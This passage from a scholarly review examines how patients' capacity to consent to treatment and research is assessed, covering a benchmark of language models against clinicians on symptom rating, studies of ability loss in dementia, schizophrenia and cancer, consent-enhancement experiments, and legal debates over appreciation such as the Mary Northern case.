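Much of the disagreement between clinicians comes from differences in strictness, so a language model that applied one standard to every transcript might reduce it. No published study appears to report how well such a model conducts or scores a capacity interview. The nearest evidence is on rating psychiatric symptoms. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians, using the consensus of an expert panel as the correct answer. The models read transcripts of three simulated interviews and rated the 100 items of a standard system for recording symptoms, whereas the clinicians had watched the full recordings.

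The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, were right on 72 per cent of items, ahead of nearly two thirds of the clinicians. GPT-5.1 scored 81 per cent on the interview about depression, 76 per cent on mania and 60 per cent on schizophrenia, while the clinicians averaged 79, 68 and 58 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that were not there, whereas the models more often marked an item as impossible to assess, even when the transcript contained enough information to rate it. In a capacity interview, this caution could be useful if it prompted a further question, but a model that only reads a finished transcript cannot ask one.

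*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* discusses the objection that capacity is too personal, and too lacking in objective standards, for a computer to assess. It responds that large language models can consider billions of variables at once. That may help a model detect more in what a patient says, but it does not provide an objective standard. Developers would have to train or test the model against expert judgments. If the experts were too strict with patients like Ruth, the model would probably be too strict with all such patients, and more consistently than any group of doctors.

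## Surveys of patient groups and the order in which abilities fail

The MacArthur study found no fixed order in which patients' abilities failed, but it tested people only once and none of its three groups had dementia. If a typical order exists, it should be easiest to find in a disease that destroys mental abilities gradually, so researchers have looked for it most directly in Alzheimer's disease.

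### Alzheimer's disease

Marson and colleagues (1995), in *Assessing the Competence of Patients With Alzheimer's Disease Under Different Legal Standards*, used a prototype of the CCTI consisting of two invented medical cases to test 15 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, 14 with moderate disease and 15 healthy older people. The questions covered five legal standards, numbered roughly from least to most demanding: showing a choice, making the reasonable choice, appreciating the consequences of the choice, giving rational reasons for it, and understanding the situation and the options.

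The healthy people, mild patients and moderate patients did about equally well on the first two standards. The mild patients did worse than the healthy people on reasoning and understanding, and the moderate patients did worse on both of these and on appreciation. This suggests that understanding and reasoning fail first, then appreciation, and that the ability to express a choice lasts longest.

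Understanding comes out as the hardest standard, which is surprising because earlier writers had often ranked it just above expressing a choice. The instrument's procedure partly explains this result. According to *Reliability of self-report versus the capacity to consent to treatment instrument*, a study of people with metastatic cancer, the interviewer presents a case aloud and in writing, then takes the written version away before asking questions. People therefore have to remember the facts to show that they understand them, and poor memory is the typical early sign of Alzheimer's disease.

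The CCTI is also a poor test of appreciation because its illnesses are invented, so someone who refuses to believe that she has Alzheimer's disease could still do well. The result also doesn't show that appreciation is intact in mild disease, since a comparison of 15 people with 15 others can easily miss a modest difference. In *Declining medical decision-making capacity in mild AD*, Huthwaite, Martin and colleagues (2006) gave the CCTI to 20 people with mild disease, who did worse than healthy people on appreciation as well as on reasoning and understanding.

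In *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) used the MacCAT-T, which asks patients whether they accept that they are ill. They interviewed 30 patients from a private psychiatric practice in Düsseldorf and 30 healthy people about a hypothetical treatment. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the patients scored significantly lower only on understanding, averaging 5.08 out of 6 against 5.50. They did so even though 53 per cent of them had university degrees, compared with 13 per cent of the healthy group. Patients who recalled fewer words from a list after a delay also tended to score lower on understanding, but not on the other abilities.

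The results for the other abilities are hard to interpret. Every healthy person got full marks on appreciation, and the published average implies that 29 of the 30 patients did too. People who deny having memory problems are probably less likely to attend such a practice or join a study of Alzheimer's disease, so the sample may have missed the patients with the poorest appreciation. The study was also small. If the true difference in reasoning were as large as the observed difference, it would have had only a 31 per cent chance of detecting it.

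### Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder

In schizophrenia, the losses are spread more evenly. *Testing decision-making competency of schizophrenia participants in clinical trials* (Hostiuc, Rusu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 13 studies that used the MacCAT-CR research interview. Patients scored lower than people without mental illness on all four abilities, though the difference in expressing a choice was tiny.

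Bipolar disorder has received less attention. *Decisional Capacity to Consent to Research Among Patients With Bipolar Disorder* (Palmer, Dunn and colleagues, 2007) compared 31 outpatients with bipolar disorder, 31 outpatients with schizophrenia and 28 healthy people. The interview concerned a real study of the side effects of antipsychotic drugs. Both patient groups understood less than the healthy people, but only the schizophrenia group did worse on appreciation, and 18 of its 31 patients still got full marks for it. The groups did not differ significantly on reasoning, and 88 of the 90 participants got full marks for expressing a choice.

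The two patient groups did not differ significantly on any ability. However, the researchers had recruited only bipolar patients who took antipsychotics and had experienced psychotic symptoms, and 61 per cent of them lived in assisted-living homes. These patients probably resembled people with schizophrenia more closely than most people with bipolar disorder do.

Morena, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare*, pooled six studies, including this one, with 189 bipolar patients and 324 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The bipolar patients did slightly better on every ability, but the difference was significant only for appreciation, at 0.23 standard deviations. When they left out two studies of acutely ill inpatients, this difference fell only to 0.21 but was no longer significant, and they concluded that the groups do not differ significantly in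 remission. The main change was the drop from 513 patients to 288, which made a small difference harder to detect.

Cognitive test results are a better guide to capacity than which of these two diagnoses a person has. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among individuals in the CATIE schizophrenia trial* (2005) reports MacCAT-CR results for 1,447 people entering the trial. Those who did better on tests of memory, attention, processing speed and reasoning scored higher on understanding, appreciation and reasoning in the interview. The severity of negative symptoms, such as blunted emotion, was also related to the scores, but the severity of positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, was not. When the researchers analysed these factors together, only working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, consistently predicted all three abilities.

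In *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized*, Josiassen, Xavier and colleagues (2025) review research of this kind and conclude that cognitive impairment threatens capacity more than the severity of psychosis does. *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function* offers some support for this. CATIE participants with poorer cognitive scores at the start were more likely to fall below the trial's cut-off for understanding during the next 18 months.

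CATIE is poorly suited to studying the effects of delusions, however. In *Competency tool not excessively burdensome*, the CATIE investigator Stroup explains that the interview screened out fewer than 5 per cent of recruits because researchers had already picked people they expected to understand the trial. Someone who believes that psychiatrists want to poison him is also unlikely to volunteer for a drug trial, so the sample would have included few people with delusions of this kind.

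The conclusion may also apply less well to treatment than to research. *Unwell in hospital but not incapable* assessed 84 inpatients with schizophrenia or a related psychosis for both kinds of decision, and found that 51 per cent had capacity to decide about research but only 31 per cent about treatment. Incapacity for research was most strongly associated with disorganised thinking, and incapacity for treatment with lack of insight, meaning that patients did not recognise their illness. The odds of lacking capacity for treatment were about 26 times higher in patients without insight, although the confidence interval ran from 4 to 193. This makes sense, because a patient who denies being ill can still follow and weigh a proposal for a research study, but will struggle to weigh the benefits of a drug for an illness he thinks he does not have.

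### Advanced cancer

Low scores also occur in patients who were not recruited for a mental disorder. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* reports interviews with 56 people who had advanced lung, oesophageal or liver cancer. On the MacCAT-T, these patients averaged 3.33 out of 6 for understanding, 3.46 out of 4 for appreciation and 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning. Their understanding scores ranged from 0 to 6.

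An earlier study of terminally ill cancer patients, by Kolva and colleagues, found similar averages of 3.49 for understanding, 3.08 for appreciation and 4.50 for reasoning. As a share of the maximum score, appreciation was the best preserved ability in both studies. Understanding was slightly weaker than reasoning in the German patients and slightly stronger in the terminally ill ones.

Distress is a possible explanation, but neither the German study nor Kolva and colleagues found a significant association between MacCAT-T scores and symptoms of anxiety or depression. Of the 48 German patients who completed a questionnaire about distress, 52 per cent reached the cut-off for anxiety symptoms and 58 per cent for depressive symptoms. A sample of this size could still miss a weak association.

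The interviewers' notes suggest a simpler explanation. Many patients did not know whether their cancer was curable, what stage it had reached or how urgently they needed treatment. Hardly any mentioned the option of treating only the symptoms. These gaps could also have lowered their reasoning scores, because patients cannot compare their treatment with an alternative they do not know about. Some of the gaps may reflect what the patients had been told, since different doctors had informed them. There was also no healthy comparison group, so nobody knows how well healthy people would have done with the same information.

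### Why raw scores do not rank the abilities

The table compares these profiles, using results from Marson and colleagues, Vossberg and colleagues, Hostiuc and colleagues, Palmer and colleagues and the two cancer studies, in that order. Scores in brackets are the comparison group's. "Similar" means the researchers found no significant difference from healthy people. The maximum scores for the four abilities are 6, 4, 8 and 2 on the MacCAT-T, and 26, 6, 8 and 2 on the MacCAT-CR.

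| Group | Instrument | Understanding | Appreciation | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Alzheimer's | Invented cases | Lower | Similar | Lower | Similar |
| Moderate Alzheimer's | Invented cases | Lower | Lower | Lower | Similar |
| Early-stage Alzheimer's | MacCAT-T | 5.08 (5.50) | 3.97 (4.00) | 7.27 (7.53) | 1.87 (1.97) |
| Schizophrenia | MacCAT-CR | 17.8 (23.7) | 3.98 (5.36) | 4.96 (6.18) | 1.90 (1.97) |
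| Bipolar disorder | MacCAT-CR | Lower | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Advanced cancer | MacCAT-T | 3.33 | 3.46 | 4.84 | Not reported |
| Terminal cancer | MacCAT-T | 3.49 | 3.08 | 4.50 | Not reported |

People with advanced cancer had far lower raw scores for understanding on the MacCAT-T than people with early Alzheimer's disease, but the two groups' tests differed in difficulty. The cancer patients answered questions about their own treatment for a life-threatening disease, whereas the Düsseldorf researchers explained a hypothetical treatment during the interview. The scores are therefore not evidence that cancer impairs understanding more than dementia does.

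Comparing abilities within one group is not much more reliable, because the reasoning questions are harder to get full marks on, which can make reasoning look like a group's weakest ability. When each score is converted to a percentage of the maximum to correct for the different score ranges, the schizophrenia patients score 68 per cent on understanding, 66 per cent on appreciation and 62 per cent on reasoning. The comparison groups also did worst on reasoning, with 77 per cent, against 91 per cent on understanding and 89 per cent on appreciation. The patients were therefore 15 percentage points behind the comparison groups on reasoning and 23 points behind on each of the other two abilities.

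A fairer measure is *d*, the gap between the average scores of patients and comparable healthy people, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. If scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.9 would put the average patient below about four in five healthy people.

Hostiuc and colleagues converted *d* into an odds ratio (OR) with the formula ln(OR) = π*d*/√3. Working backwards from their odds ratio for understanding, which was 0.18, gives

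*d* = √3 × ln(0.18) / π = −0.95

so the patients were a little under one standard deviation behind. The table does the same for each ability. Its first column gives the pooled difference in points, which differs somewhat from the gap between the simple averages above because the pooling gave some studies more weight than others.

| | Points behind | As a share of the scale | Standard deviations behind |
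|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.43 | 17% | 0.9 |
| Appreciation | 1.17 | 20% | 0.9 |
| Reasoning | 1.29 | 16% | 0.7 |
| Choice | 0.05 | 3% | 0.3 |

Hostiuc and colleagues conclude that understanding and reasoning are the most affected abilities in schizophrenia. These two show the largest raw differences, but when the differences are measured in standard deviations, appreciation is more affected than reasoning and about as affected as understanding. The confidence intervals for the three abilities overlap too much to say with confidence which is worst affected.

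Even in standard deviations, the scales are not entirely comparable. Random error spreads scores out and shrinks *d*, which makes a deficit easier to find in understanding, the longest and most precise scale on the MacCAT-CR. Poor performance on cognitive tests has also gone with poor understanding more consistently than with the other abilities. *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function* suggests that this may be partly because the understanding scale has at least three times the range of the others. The scale for expressing a choice has only 2 points and nearly everyone gets both, so it would miss a mild loss of that ability.

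### Following the same people over time

Even with perfect scales, a survey can mislead about the order in which abilities fail, because it tests each person only once. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people with a disease lose understanding first and the other 40 lose appreciation first. In a survey of mild cases, more people would have poor understanding than poor appreciation, and in a survey of severe cases, nearly everyone would have lost both. Understanding would appear to fail first, even though 40 people lost appreciation first. The mild and moderate patients in the 1995 study were different people, so their results could hide a mixture like this.

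Okonkwo, Griffith and colleagues (2008), in *Medical decision-making capacity in mild cognitive impairment*, came closer to observing the order. They gave the CCTI to 88 healthy older people and 116 people with mild cognitive impairment, who had memory problems but not dementia, and repeated it once a year for up to three years. Only understanding declined significantly faster in the patients. Their understanding scores fell by 0.79 points a year, while the healthy group's rose by 0.61.

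During the study, 22 patients developed Alzheimer's disease. The researchers estimated that a typical patient who had developed it by the first follow-up lost 3.07 points on understanding at that stage and a further 2.23 points each year afterwards. Patients who did not develop it lost about 0.51 points a year. Reasoning may also have dropped when the disease developed, but the change was not statistically significant.

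This is the best evidence that understanding fails first in Alzheimer's disease, but the study began too late to prove it. At the first test, the patients already scored lower than the healthy group on understanding, appreciation and reasoning. In the same team's earlier study, people with mild cognitive impairment averaged 49.78 out of 78 on understanding and healthy people averaged 62.1, according to SOAR's *Research Highlights*, an American digest of research on ageing. That gap of about 12 points is far larger than what these patients typically lost in a year of follow-up. Much of the decline must have happened before the first test, so appreciation or reasoning could have started to decline before understanding did.

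Follow-up was also limited because people joined the study at different times. Only 62 patients had a second test, 42 a third and 11 a fourth. Okonkwo and colleagues think a longer study would probably be needed to detect declines in the other abilities.

Studies of people who already had dementia produced different results. Huthwaite and colleagues found no significant decline in any ability among their 20 patients after one year. After two years, appreciation, reasoning and understanding had all declined, and expressing a choice was beginning to. Moye, Karel and colleagues (2006), in *Neuropsychological Predictors of Decision-Making Capacity over 9 Months in Mild-to-Moderate Dementia*, interviewed 53 people with dementia twice, using the MacCAT-T. The number with impaired capacity rose from 5 (9.4 per cent) to 14 (26.4 per cent). These patients had poorer understanding than people without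 dementia at both interviews, but the decline between interviews was in reasoning.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different instruments. The MacCAT-T tests each part of the information right after explaining it, so a failing memory lowers understanding scores less than it does on the CCTI. Patients must still hold several facts in mind to compare options, which might be why reasoning was the ability that declined. The studies also covered different stages of illness and lengths of time.

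All three follow-up studies analysed change mainly through group results, which, like surveys, can hide differences between patients in the order of loss. Huthwaite and colleagues also classed each patient as capable, marginally capable or incapable under each standard. The proportion who were less than fully capable grew for all four abilities, but these proportions do not show whether the patients who lost appreciation had already lost understanding. Establishing that would require following each person from before the first loss, using scales precise enough to detect it.

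The evidence is more consistent about which abilities are preserved. In every patient group that was compared with healthy people, the ability to express a choice was similar or only slightly worse. Patients with Alzheimer's disease also kept making the "reasonable" choice. In the study by Huthwaite and colleagues, their performance on that standard stayed stable for two years while their understanding, appreciation and reasoning declined.

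## Experiments that change how information is presented

A patient can score badly because the information was poorly explained, as may have happened to some of the patients with advanced cancer. To find out how much the explanation contributes to low scores, researchers explain the information again and retest people, or give different groups different versions of the same information.

### Teaching people and testing them again

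In 2000, William Carpenter, Appelbaum and colleagues reported an influential experiment with 30 people who had schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and 24 people without mental illness. According to Hostiuc and colleagues, 20 of the patients were in hospital, and the MacCAT-CR interview was about a randomised trial of a new antipsychotic. The patients scored worse than the comparison group. The researchers then gave the people who had scored poorly extra teaching about the trial and tested them again. This time the patients did as well as the comparison group.

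That is a fairly modest standard. *Competence to Consent to Research Among Long-Stay Inpatients With Chronic Schizophrenia* (2003) reports that the same 24 healthy comparison participants had understanding scores ranging from 10 to 25 out of 26. At least one of them would have scored below the cut-off of 15 that the CATIE trial later used.

Some of the improvement may also have had nothing to do with the teaching. Some people who score low on a first test are tired or unlucky that day, and they tend to do better the next time even without teaching. By the second test, they have also heard the questions before. Carpenter and colleagues taught all the poor scorers, so they had no untaught group to use for estimating the size of these effects.

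Repeated teaching helps healthy people as well as patients. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 55 per cent of patients and 33 per cent of controls at first scored too low to take part. After repeated teaching, the figures fell to 7 and 3 per cent. Since so many controls also failed after the initial explanation, much of the patients' failure probably had the same cause as theirs.

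Wirshing and colleagues questioned 49 people with schizophrenia about a study, explained whatever they had got wrong, and repeated this until all 49 got everything right. Someone can learn which answer the researcher wants without understanding the reason for it, so the researchers repeated the questions a week later. Dunn (2007), in *Ethical Issues in Schizophrenia*, notes that patients with disorganised thinking tended to do poorly on this later test, whereas other psychotic symptoms made no difference.

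In Psychiatric News' *Schizophrenia May Not Impair Decision-Making Ability*, Appelbaum concluded from research of this kind that clinicians might think of many incompetent patients as having "something akin to a learning disorder". Such patients may be able to decide if they get more time, more repetition and the information in several forms. Carpenter's results fit this view, since poor scores were associated much more with cognitive impairment than with the severity of symptoms.

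### Visual and memory aids in Alzheimer's disease

Repetition may help less when a disease destroys memory, so researchers have also tried visual aids for people with dementia. Vossberg and colleagues randomly assigned their 30 patients with early Alzheimer's disease to an ordinary MacCAT-T interview or one with three visual aids: a brain scan showing shrinkage, a diagram of the drug's effect over time, and the drug itself in its box, which patients could handle. Patients could look at each aid for up to ten minutes but usually took two or three.

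| | Maximum | Without aids (16 patients) | With aids (14 patients) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 6 | 5.27 | 4.85 | −0.42 |
| Appreciation | 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 | −0.07 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 7.50 | 7.00 | −0.50 |
| Choice | 2 | 1.94 | 1.79 | −0.15 |

Patients given the aids scored slightly lower on all four abilities, though none of the differences was significant after adjustment for age, sex and education. The study was too small to rule out a benefit. It had only a 37 per cent chance of detecting a true difference in understanding as large as the one observed, and a smaller chance for the other abilities. It also could not have shown an improvement in appreciation, because every patient without aids already had full marks.

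Vossberg and colleagues suspect that the scan and the diagram were distracting or hard to follow. Patients who tried the aids beforehand had all called them helpful, so patients' opinions of an aid are a poor guide to whether it works. The aids also did little to address the patients' main difficulty, since seeing a picture of her own brain does not help a patient restate a drug's risks.

*Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes an experiment in which a simpler aid did work. Rubright and colleagues gave people with very mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease a one-page memory and organisation aid. It improved their understanding on the MacCAT-CR, probably because they had less to hold in mind during the interview. A person who reads from the page can still show understanding, because she has to make sense of what it says, and she can have the same page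 in front of her when she makes the real decision.

More elaborate methods have had mixed results in dementia. Vossberg and colleagues cite a comparison in which people understood a slideshow and an improved consent form equally well, and scores were higher when the information was explained again aloud. They also cite a 2018 trial by Palmer and others, which included 114 people with Alzheimer's disease. Multimedia tools made no significant difference in that trial, even though the enhanced procedure also corrected participants' mistakes. Correcting mistakes therefore seems less dependable in Alzheimer's disease than in schizophrenia, perhaps because patients forget the corrections as well.

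### Shorter forms and videos

Experiments with healthy people can show how much of the difficulty comes from the documents. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a trial of a drug to prevent strokes. About a third read the 21-page form that a drug company had used in the real trial. The others read a 14-page or a 3-page version in simpler language, with tables and timelines. Everyone then answered the same 14 questions without looking back at the form.

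| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Questions answered correctly | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

More than two thirds of the people who read the real form could not name the drug's most common risk. If a patient with schizophrenia had given the same answer, an assessor might well have blamed the schizophrenia. The medium form raised the average score by about two questions out of 14. Readers of the shortest form did not score significantly better than readers of the longest, and they were the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures. Emanuel and colleagues add that less educated people, who might have been expected to gain most from simpler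 language, did not benefit more than others from the medium form.

Replacing text with video, or adding video to it, has done little to improve understanding in recent trials. In *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, 921 young people in Zimbabwe averaged 25.4 out of 30 whether they watched a video or used a paper information sheet. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* reports a 2026 trial that added a video of a doctor, a video of a patient or an animation to an electronic form. Among the 884 people who completed it, 84 to 87 per cent in every group got at least five of seven questions right, and none of the videos led to better results than text alone. People in both trials already did well with text, which left little room for improvement.

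Changing the medium also seems to matter less than finding and correcting mistakes. An earlier experiment included people with schizophrenia and two other groups. Graphics on the form and the presence of a third person to help were not associated with better understanding, but repeated feedback was, in all three groups. Dunn describes a review in which 25 of 34 studies found that some change to the consent procedure improved understanding or recall. The successful methods included clearer organisation, previews, summaries, and repeated testing with feedback. However, only five of the 34 studies included psychiatric patients.

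### Which abilities improve

Most of these experiments measured only whether people knew the facts. Hostiuc and colleagues provide the best comparison across all four abilities, because they separately pooled three studies of enhanced consent in schizophrenia, with 102 patients and 69 controls. The table shows how many points patients scored below controls on the MacCAT-CR under ordinary and enhanced consent.

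| | Ordinary consent | Enhanced consent | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 26 | 4.43 | 2.73 | 1.70 |
| Appreciation, out of 6 | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning, out of 8 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

There was almost no gap in expressing a choice under either procedure. Hostiuc and colleagues report that the enhanced procedures significantly improved every ability, but their own confidence intervals don't support this. A rough check divides each reduction by its standard error, which one can work out from the widths of the intervals. For understanding, this gives

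*z* = (4.43 − 2.73) / √(0.68² + 1.14²) = 1.3

whereas a significant result would need a *z* of about 2. Hostiuc and colleagues give 13.3. The same calculation gives 0.6 for reasoning and 3.1 for appreciation. It treats the two sets of results as independent, which they are not entirely, since the same three studies also supplied some of the results for ordinary consent. The patients and controls also differed from study to study. Even so, appreciation shows the clearest improvement of the three, which is unexpected for the ability that seems to depend least on how well somebody explains things.

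The reason may be what the research interview counts as appreciation. The interviewer asks what joining or not joining the study would mean for the person's own situation. Many volunteers, with or without a mental illness, wrongly believe that the researchers will choose each person's treatment solely for that person's benefit, and a clear explanation can correct this mistake. The beliefs that lower appreciation scores on the MacCAT-T may be harder to correct this way. For example, a slideshow about heart valves would give Ruth, the invented heart patient, no reason to stop believing that her neighbour has bribed the surgeon.

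Some evidence suggests that training may not improve appreciation. *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function* describes a small study by Naughton and colleagues of metacognitive training, which teaches patients to notice biases in their own thinking. Understanding and reasoning improved, but appreciation did not. The study had no control group, and it tried to change how patients think rather than the way information was presented to them. No experiment described here tested whether a better explanation changed the minds of patients who denied being ill.

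The evidence on reasoning is weaker still. The patients' average reasoning score was half a point higher in the studies of enhanced consent than in the studies of ordinary consent, but the controls' average was half a point lower, which by itself would narrow the gap between the groups. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* gives one reason to expect little improvement. People who watched a video and people who read a form both got about 90 per cent of the factual questions right, but only about 35 per cent of each group correctly answered the one question that required an inference from the facts. That question may just have been hard, but the result suggests that people can learn facts without being able to use them.

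### Passing a test on a simplified disclosure

Simplifying an explanation can mean presenting the same facts more clearly or presenting fewer facts. Either can raise a patient's score, because the MacArthur interviews test understanding only of what the clinician has disclosed.

Suppose ten facts matter to Ruth's decision about her heart valve. After a full explanation, she can restate six of them, or 60 per cent. Her surgeon then tries a simpler version with four of the facts, and she restates all four. Her score has risen to 100 per cent, but she can now restate two fewer facts. She may still be better placed to decide, provided those four matter most to her. She is probably worse placed if the surgeon has left out the risk of a stroke, even though her score is perfect.

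Assessing the other abilities doesn't reveal what was left out either, because those assessments also depend on the disclosure. The assessor can't ask Ruth whether she believes in a risk that nobody has mentioned. If the surgeon never mentions tablets as an alternative, Ruth can still get full marks for reasoning by comparing the operation with doing nothing and reaching a sensible conclusion.

The expert list for lecanemab, the Alzheimer's drug, shows how this could happen. The panel that Karneboge and colleagues consulted left out the higher risk of brain swelling and bleeding in people who carry the ApoE ε4 gene variant. Suppose a carrier learns that 3 per cent of patients have symptoms from these side effects, and accepts that the figure applies to her. She would get credit for understanding it, even if she had missed her doctor's warning that her own risk is probably higher.

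To compare two disclosures fairly, researchers therefore have to ask everyone the same questions, including questions about facts that the simpler version may leave out. Emanuel and colleagues did this, which allowed them to find that the shortest form was no better than the longest. Asking readers of the shortest form how well informed they felt would not have revealed this, since 96 per cent felt well informed. On a hospital ward, the clinician usually writes the questions from the same disclosure that the patient has just heard, so neither is likely to notice what it left out.

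## Arguments over what appreciation requires

*Varieties of decisional incapacity* notes wide agreement that patients must take in the information and communicate a choice, but less agreement about what has to happen in between. It describes appreciation as the ability to form adequate beliefs about one's situation, and most of the dispute is over what counts as adequate. Writers disagree about how far a patient's beliefs can differ from her doctor's, and about whether she must also be able to imagine how her life would feel after each choice.

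### A patient who expected her feet to heal

Much of the argument can be tested on the case of Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman who lived alone in Tennessee. The Tennessee Court of Appeals' *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978) records that she had gangrene in both feet after frostbite and burns. Her surgeons wanted to amputate, and put her chance of survival at about 50 per cent with the operation and 5 to 10 per cent without it. She refused because she thought her feet were black from soot or dirt and was adamant that they would heal.

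On other subjects she was lucid and had a good memory, and the judges who visited her in intensive care found her intelligent and articulate. But while they were there, she looked at her feet and would not accept that the flesh was dead. When a judge asked whether she would rather die than lose her feet, she answered "possibly". The court held that she lacked the capacity to decide about the amputation, and it authorised a state official to consent for her if both surgeons certified an emergency. The surgeons never operated, because complications had made surgery more dangerous. She died that May when a clot from the dead tissue reached a vital organ.

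Accounts differ on how much of the surgeons' warning Northern had grasped. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's version, based on Abernethy's *Compassion, control, and decisions about competency* (1984), the woman has dementia and seems confused. She can repeat her surgeons' view that she may die of gangrene, but she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. The judgment does not mention dementia, and one judge, Drowota, doubted that Northern had taken in what her doctors were telling her. If she had not, she lacked understanding as well. The case would isolate appreciation if she could repeat the warning and simply did not believe it.

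### Three conditions for a failure of appreciation

Grisso and Appelbaum count a patient's belief as a failure of appreciation only if it badly distorts reality, results from impaired thinking or feeling, and bears on the decision. A patient can therefore disagree with a doctor without failing to appreciate the situation.

Northern's belief seems to meet all three conditions. It contradicted what she could see and smell, her psychiatrist put it down to psychotic denial, and she refused surgery because of it. Berg and colleagues give a very similar example of a woman who refuses treatment because she thinks her badly discoloured leg is only dirty. They stress that she is incompetent because the delusion prevents her from working out what will happen if she refuses, not simply because she has a delusion. LE, whose amputation an English court authorised in 2026, had the same belief about her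 fingers and toes.

A delusion undermines appreciation only if it bears on the decision, so patients with irrelevant delusions can still decide. Drowota cites *In re Yetter* (1973), in which a Pennsylvania court declined to order surgery for a woman who gave delusional reasons for refusing it. She had refused the same surgery while competent, and the delusions were not her main reason. The Tennessee judges would have respected Northern's refusal if she had told them she preferred death to losing her feet.

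A delusion can also lead a patient to agree with the doctors. Berg and colleagues imagine a man who wants to enter a psychiatric hospital because he thinks ultraviolet waves from the ceiling lights will make the treatment work. A strict assessor could find that he lacks appreciation and turn him away. A task force of the American Psychiatric Association would let him admit himself if he understood that he was entering a hospital for treatment and might not be able to leave at once. It reasoned that voluntary admission carries little risk and that compulsory admission would probably restrict his liberty more.

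The condition about impaired thinking or feeling explains why a Christian Scientist passes. Suppose she has gangrene and believes that prayer will heal it. Her surgeons may think her as mistaken as Northern, and her belief bears on the decision. But she learned it from her church and shares it with other members, so it is not a sign that her thinking is impaired. She can also accept that she has gangrene and that her surgeons expect her to die. Nobody taught Northern that her feet were sooty, and she kept believing it despite the evidence in front of her. Religious belief is harder to separate from impairment when a patient also has a delusion, and Berg and colleagues observe that courts then tend to err on the side of religion.

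Critics can object that this condition lets assessors decide capacity by diagnosis, which they are not allowed to do. If two patients doubt that a drug will help them and only one has schizophrenia, an assessor may blame his doubt on the illness and accept the other patient's as ordinary caution. The reply is that the condition concerns the cause of a particular belief. The patient with schizophrenia passes if he doubts the drug because it did nothing for him last year. A patient with no psychiatric history can also fail. Hawkins describes a man made psychotic by his stay in intensive care, who understands that the people around him are telling him he is seriously ill but believes that he is fine and that they are not really doctors.

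This reply works in principle, but assessors often have little evidence about what caused a belief. Northern's psychiatrist found her generally lucid and sane, and he seems to have inferred that her denial was psychotic mainly from the denial itself. The judges wrote several times that she was "unable or unwilling" to face the facts. If she was only unwilling, she may still have had the ability to appreciate them. The same distinction later divided the Canadian judges in *Starson v. Swayze*.

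### Saks's test of patently false beliefs

Doctors are sometimes wrong, so a patient who disbelieves them is not necessarily mistaken. Saks (1991), in *Competency to Refuse Treatment*, calls it naive to require patients to believe what their doctors tell them, because medical truth is elusive and many if not most people hold some belief that departs from accepted medical opinion. She would find patients incompetent only if they could not follow the information or if a patently false belief affected their decision.

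Saks counts a belief as patently false if it is a delusion in the sense used in the law of wills, which is a belief that no evidence supports. Someone who holds such a belief has lost the ability to assess evidence, at least on that subject, so Saks does not need to show separately that an illness caused the belief.

Saks also considers a looser test, under which patients need only understand the information and believe that their doctor believes it. Drowota came close to this test. He would have respected any decision Northern made if she had perceived the look and smell of her feet and recognized that her doctors were advising surgery to save her life. Saks thinks this test is not enough, because a patient could accept that her doctor is sincere and still think that evil spirits control all doctors.

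Under Saks's test, Northern was entitled to doubt that she would die, because her own surgeons gave her a 5 to 10 per cent chance of surviving without the operation. Her belief about the soot had no support, and neither did her belief that her feet would heal, because the doctors testified that the dead flesh would fall off the bones even if she lived. Saks also concludes that Northern lacked capacity, but on the ground that she could not accept that her doctors expected her to die. That reason would not apply to a woman who could repeat the doctors' warning and knew that they meant it, but she would still fail the test if she believed what Northern did about her feet.

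Abernethy would have let Northern decide. She notes that hospital patients sometimes have their competence challenged when they refuse treatment. She would find a patient incompetent only if the incompetence were general, meaning that the patient could neither take in information, even on emotionally neutral subjects, nor make ordinary decisions unrelated to the crisis. This standard would protect patients from doctors who mistake refusal for incapacity. But it gives up the principle that capacity is relative to the decision, which the Tennessee judges illustrated with a blind person who can tell the shape of a small object by handling it but cannot tell the shape of a cloud. Under Abernethy's standard, some people who managed everything else well would be left to die because of a single delusion.

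Berg and colleagues criticise Saks's test for combining several abilities without identifying any of them clearly, which makes it hard for clinicians to measure. They add that somebody still has to decide which beliefs are patently false. Saks admits that this can be difficult, since people disagree about what counts as evidence and sensory evidence neither supports nor refutes many religious beliefs. Most courts have avoided the problem by holding that religious beliefs are not delusions. Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions deal with the Christian Scientist more neatly, because an assessor can ask where her belief came from without asking whether prayer works. Saks's test has the advantage of not requiring the assessor to speculate about what caused a belief.

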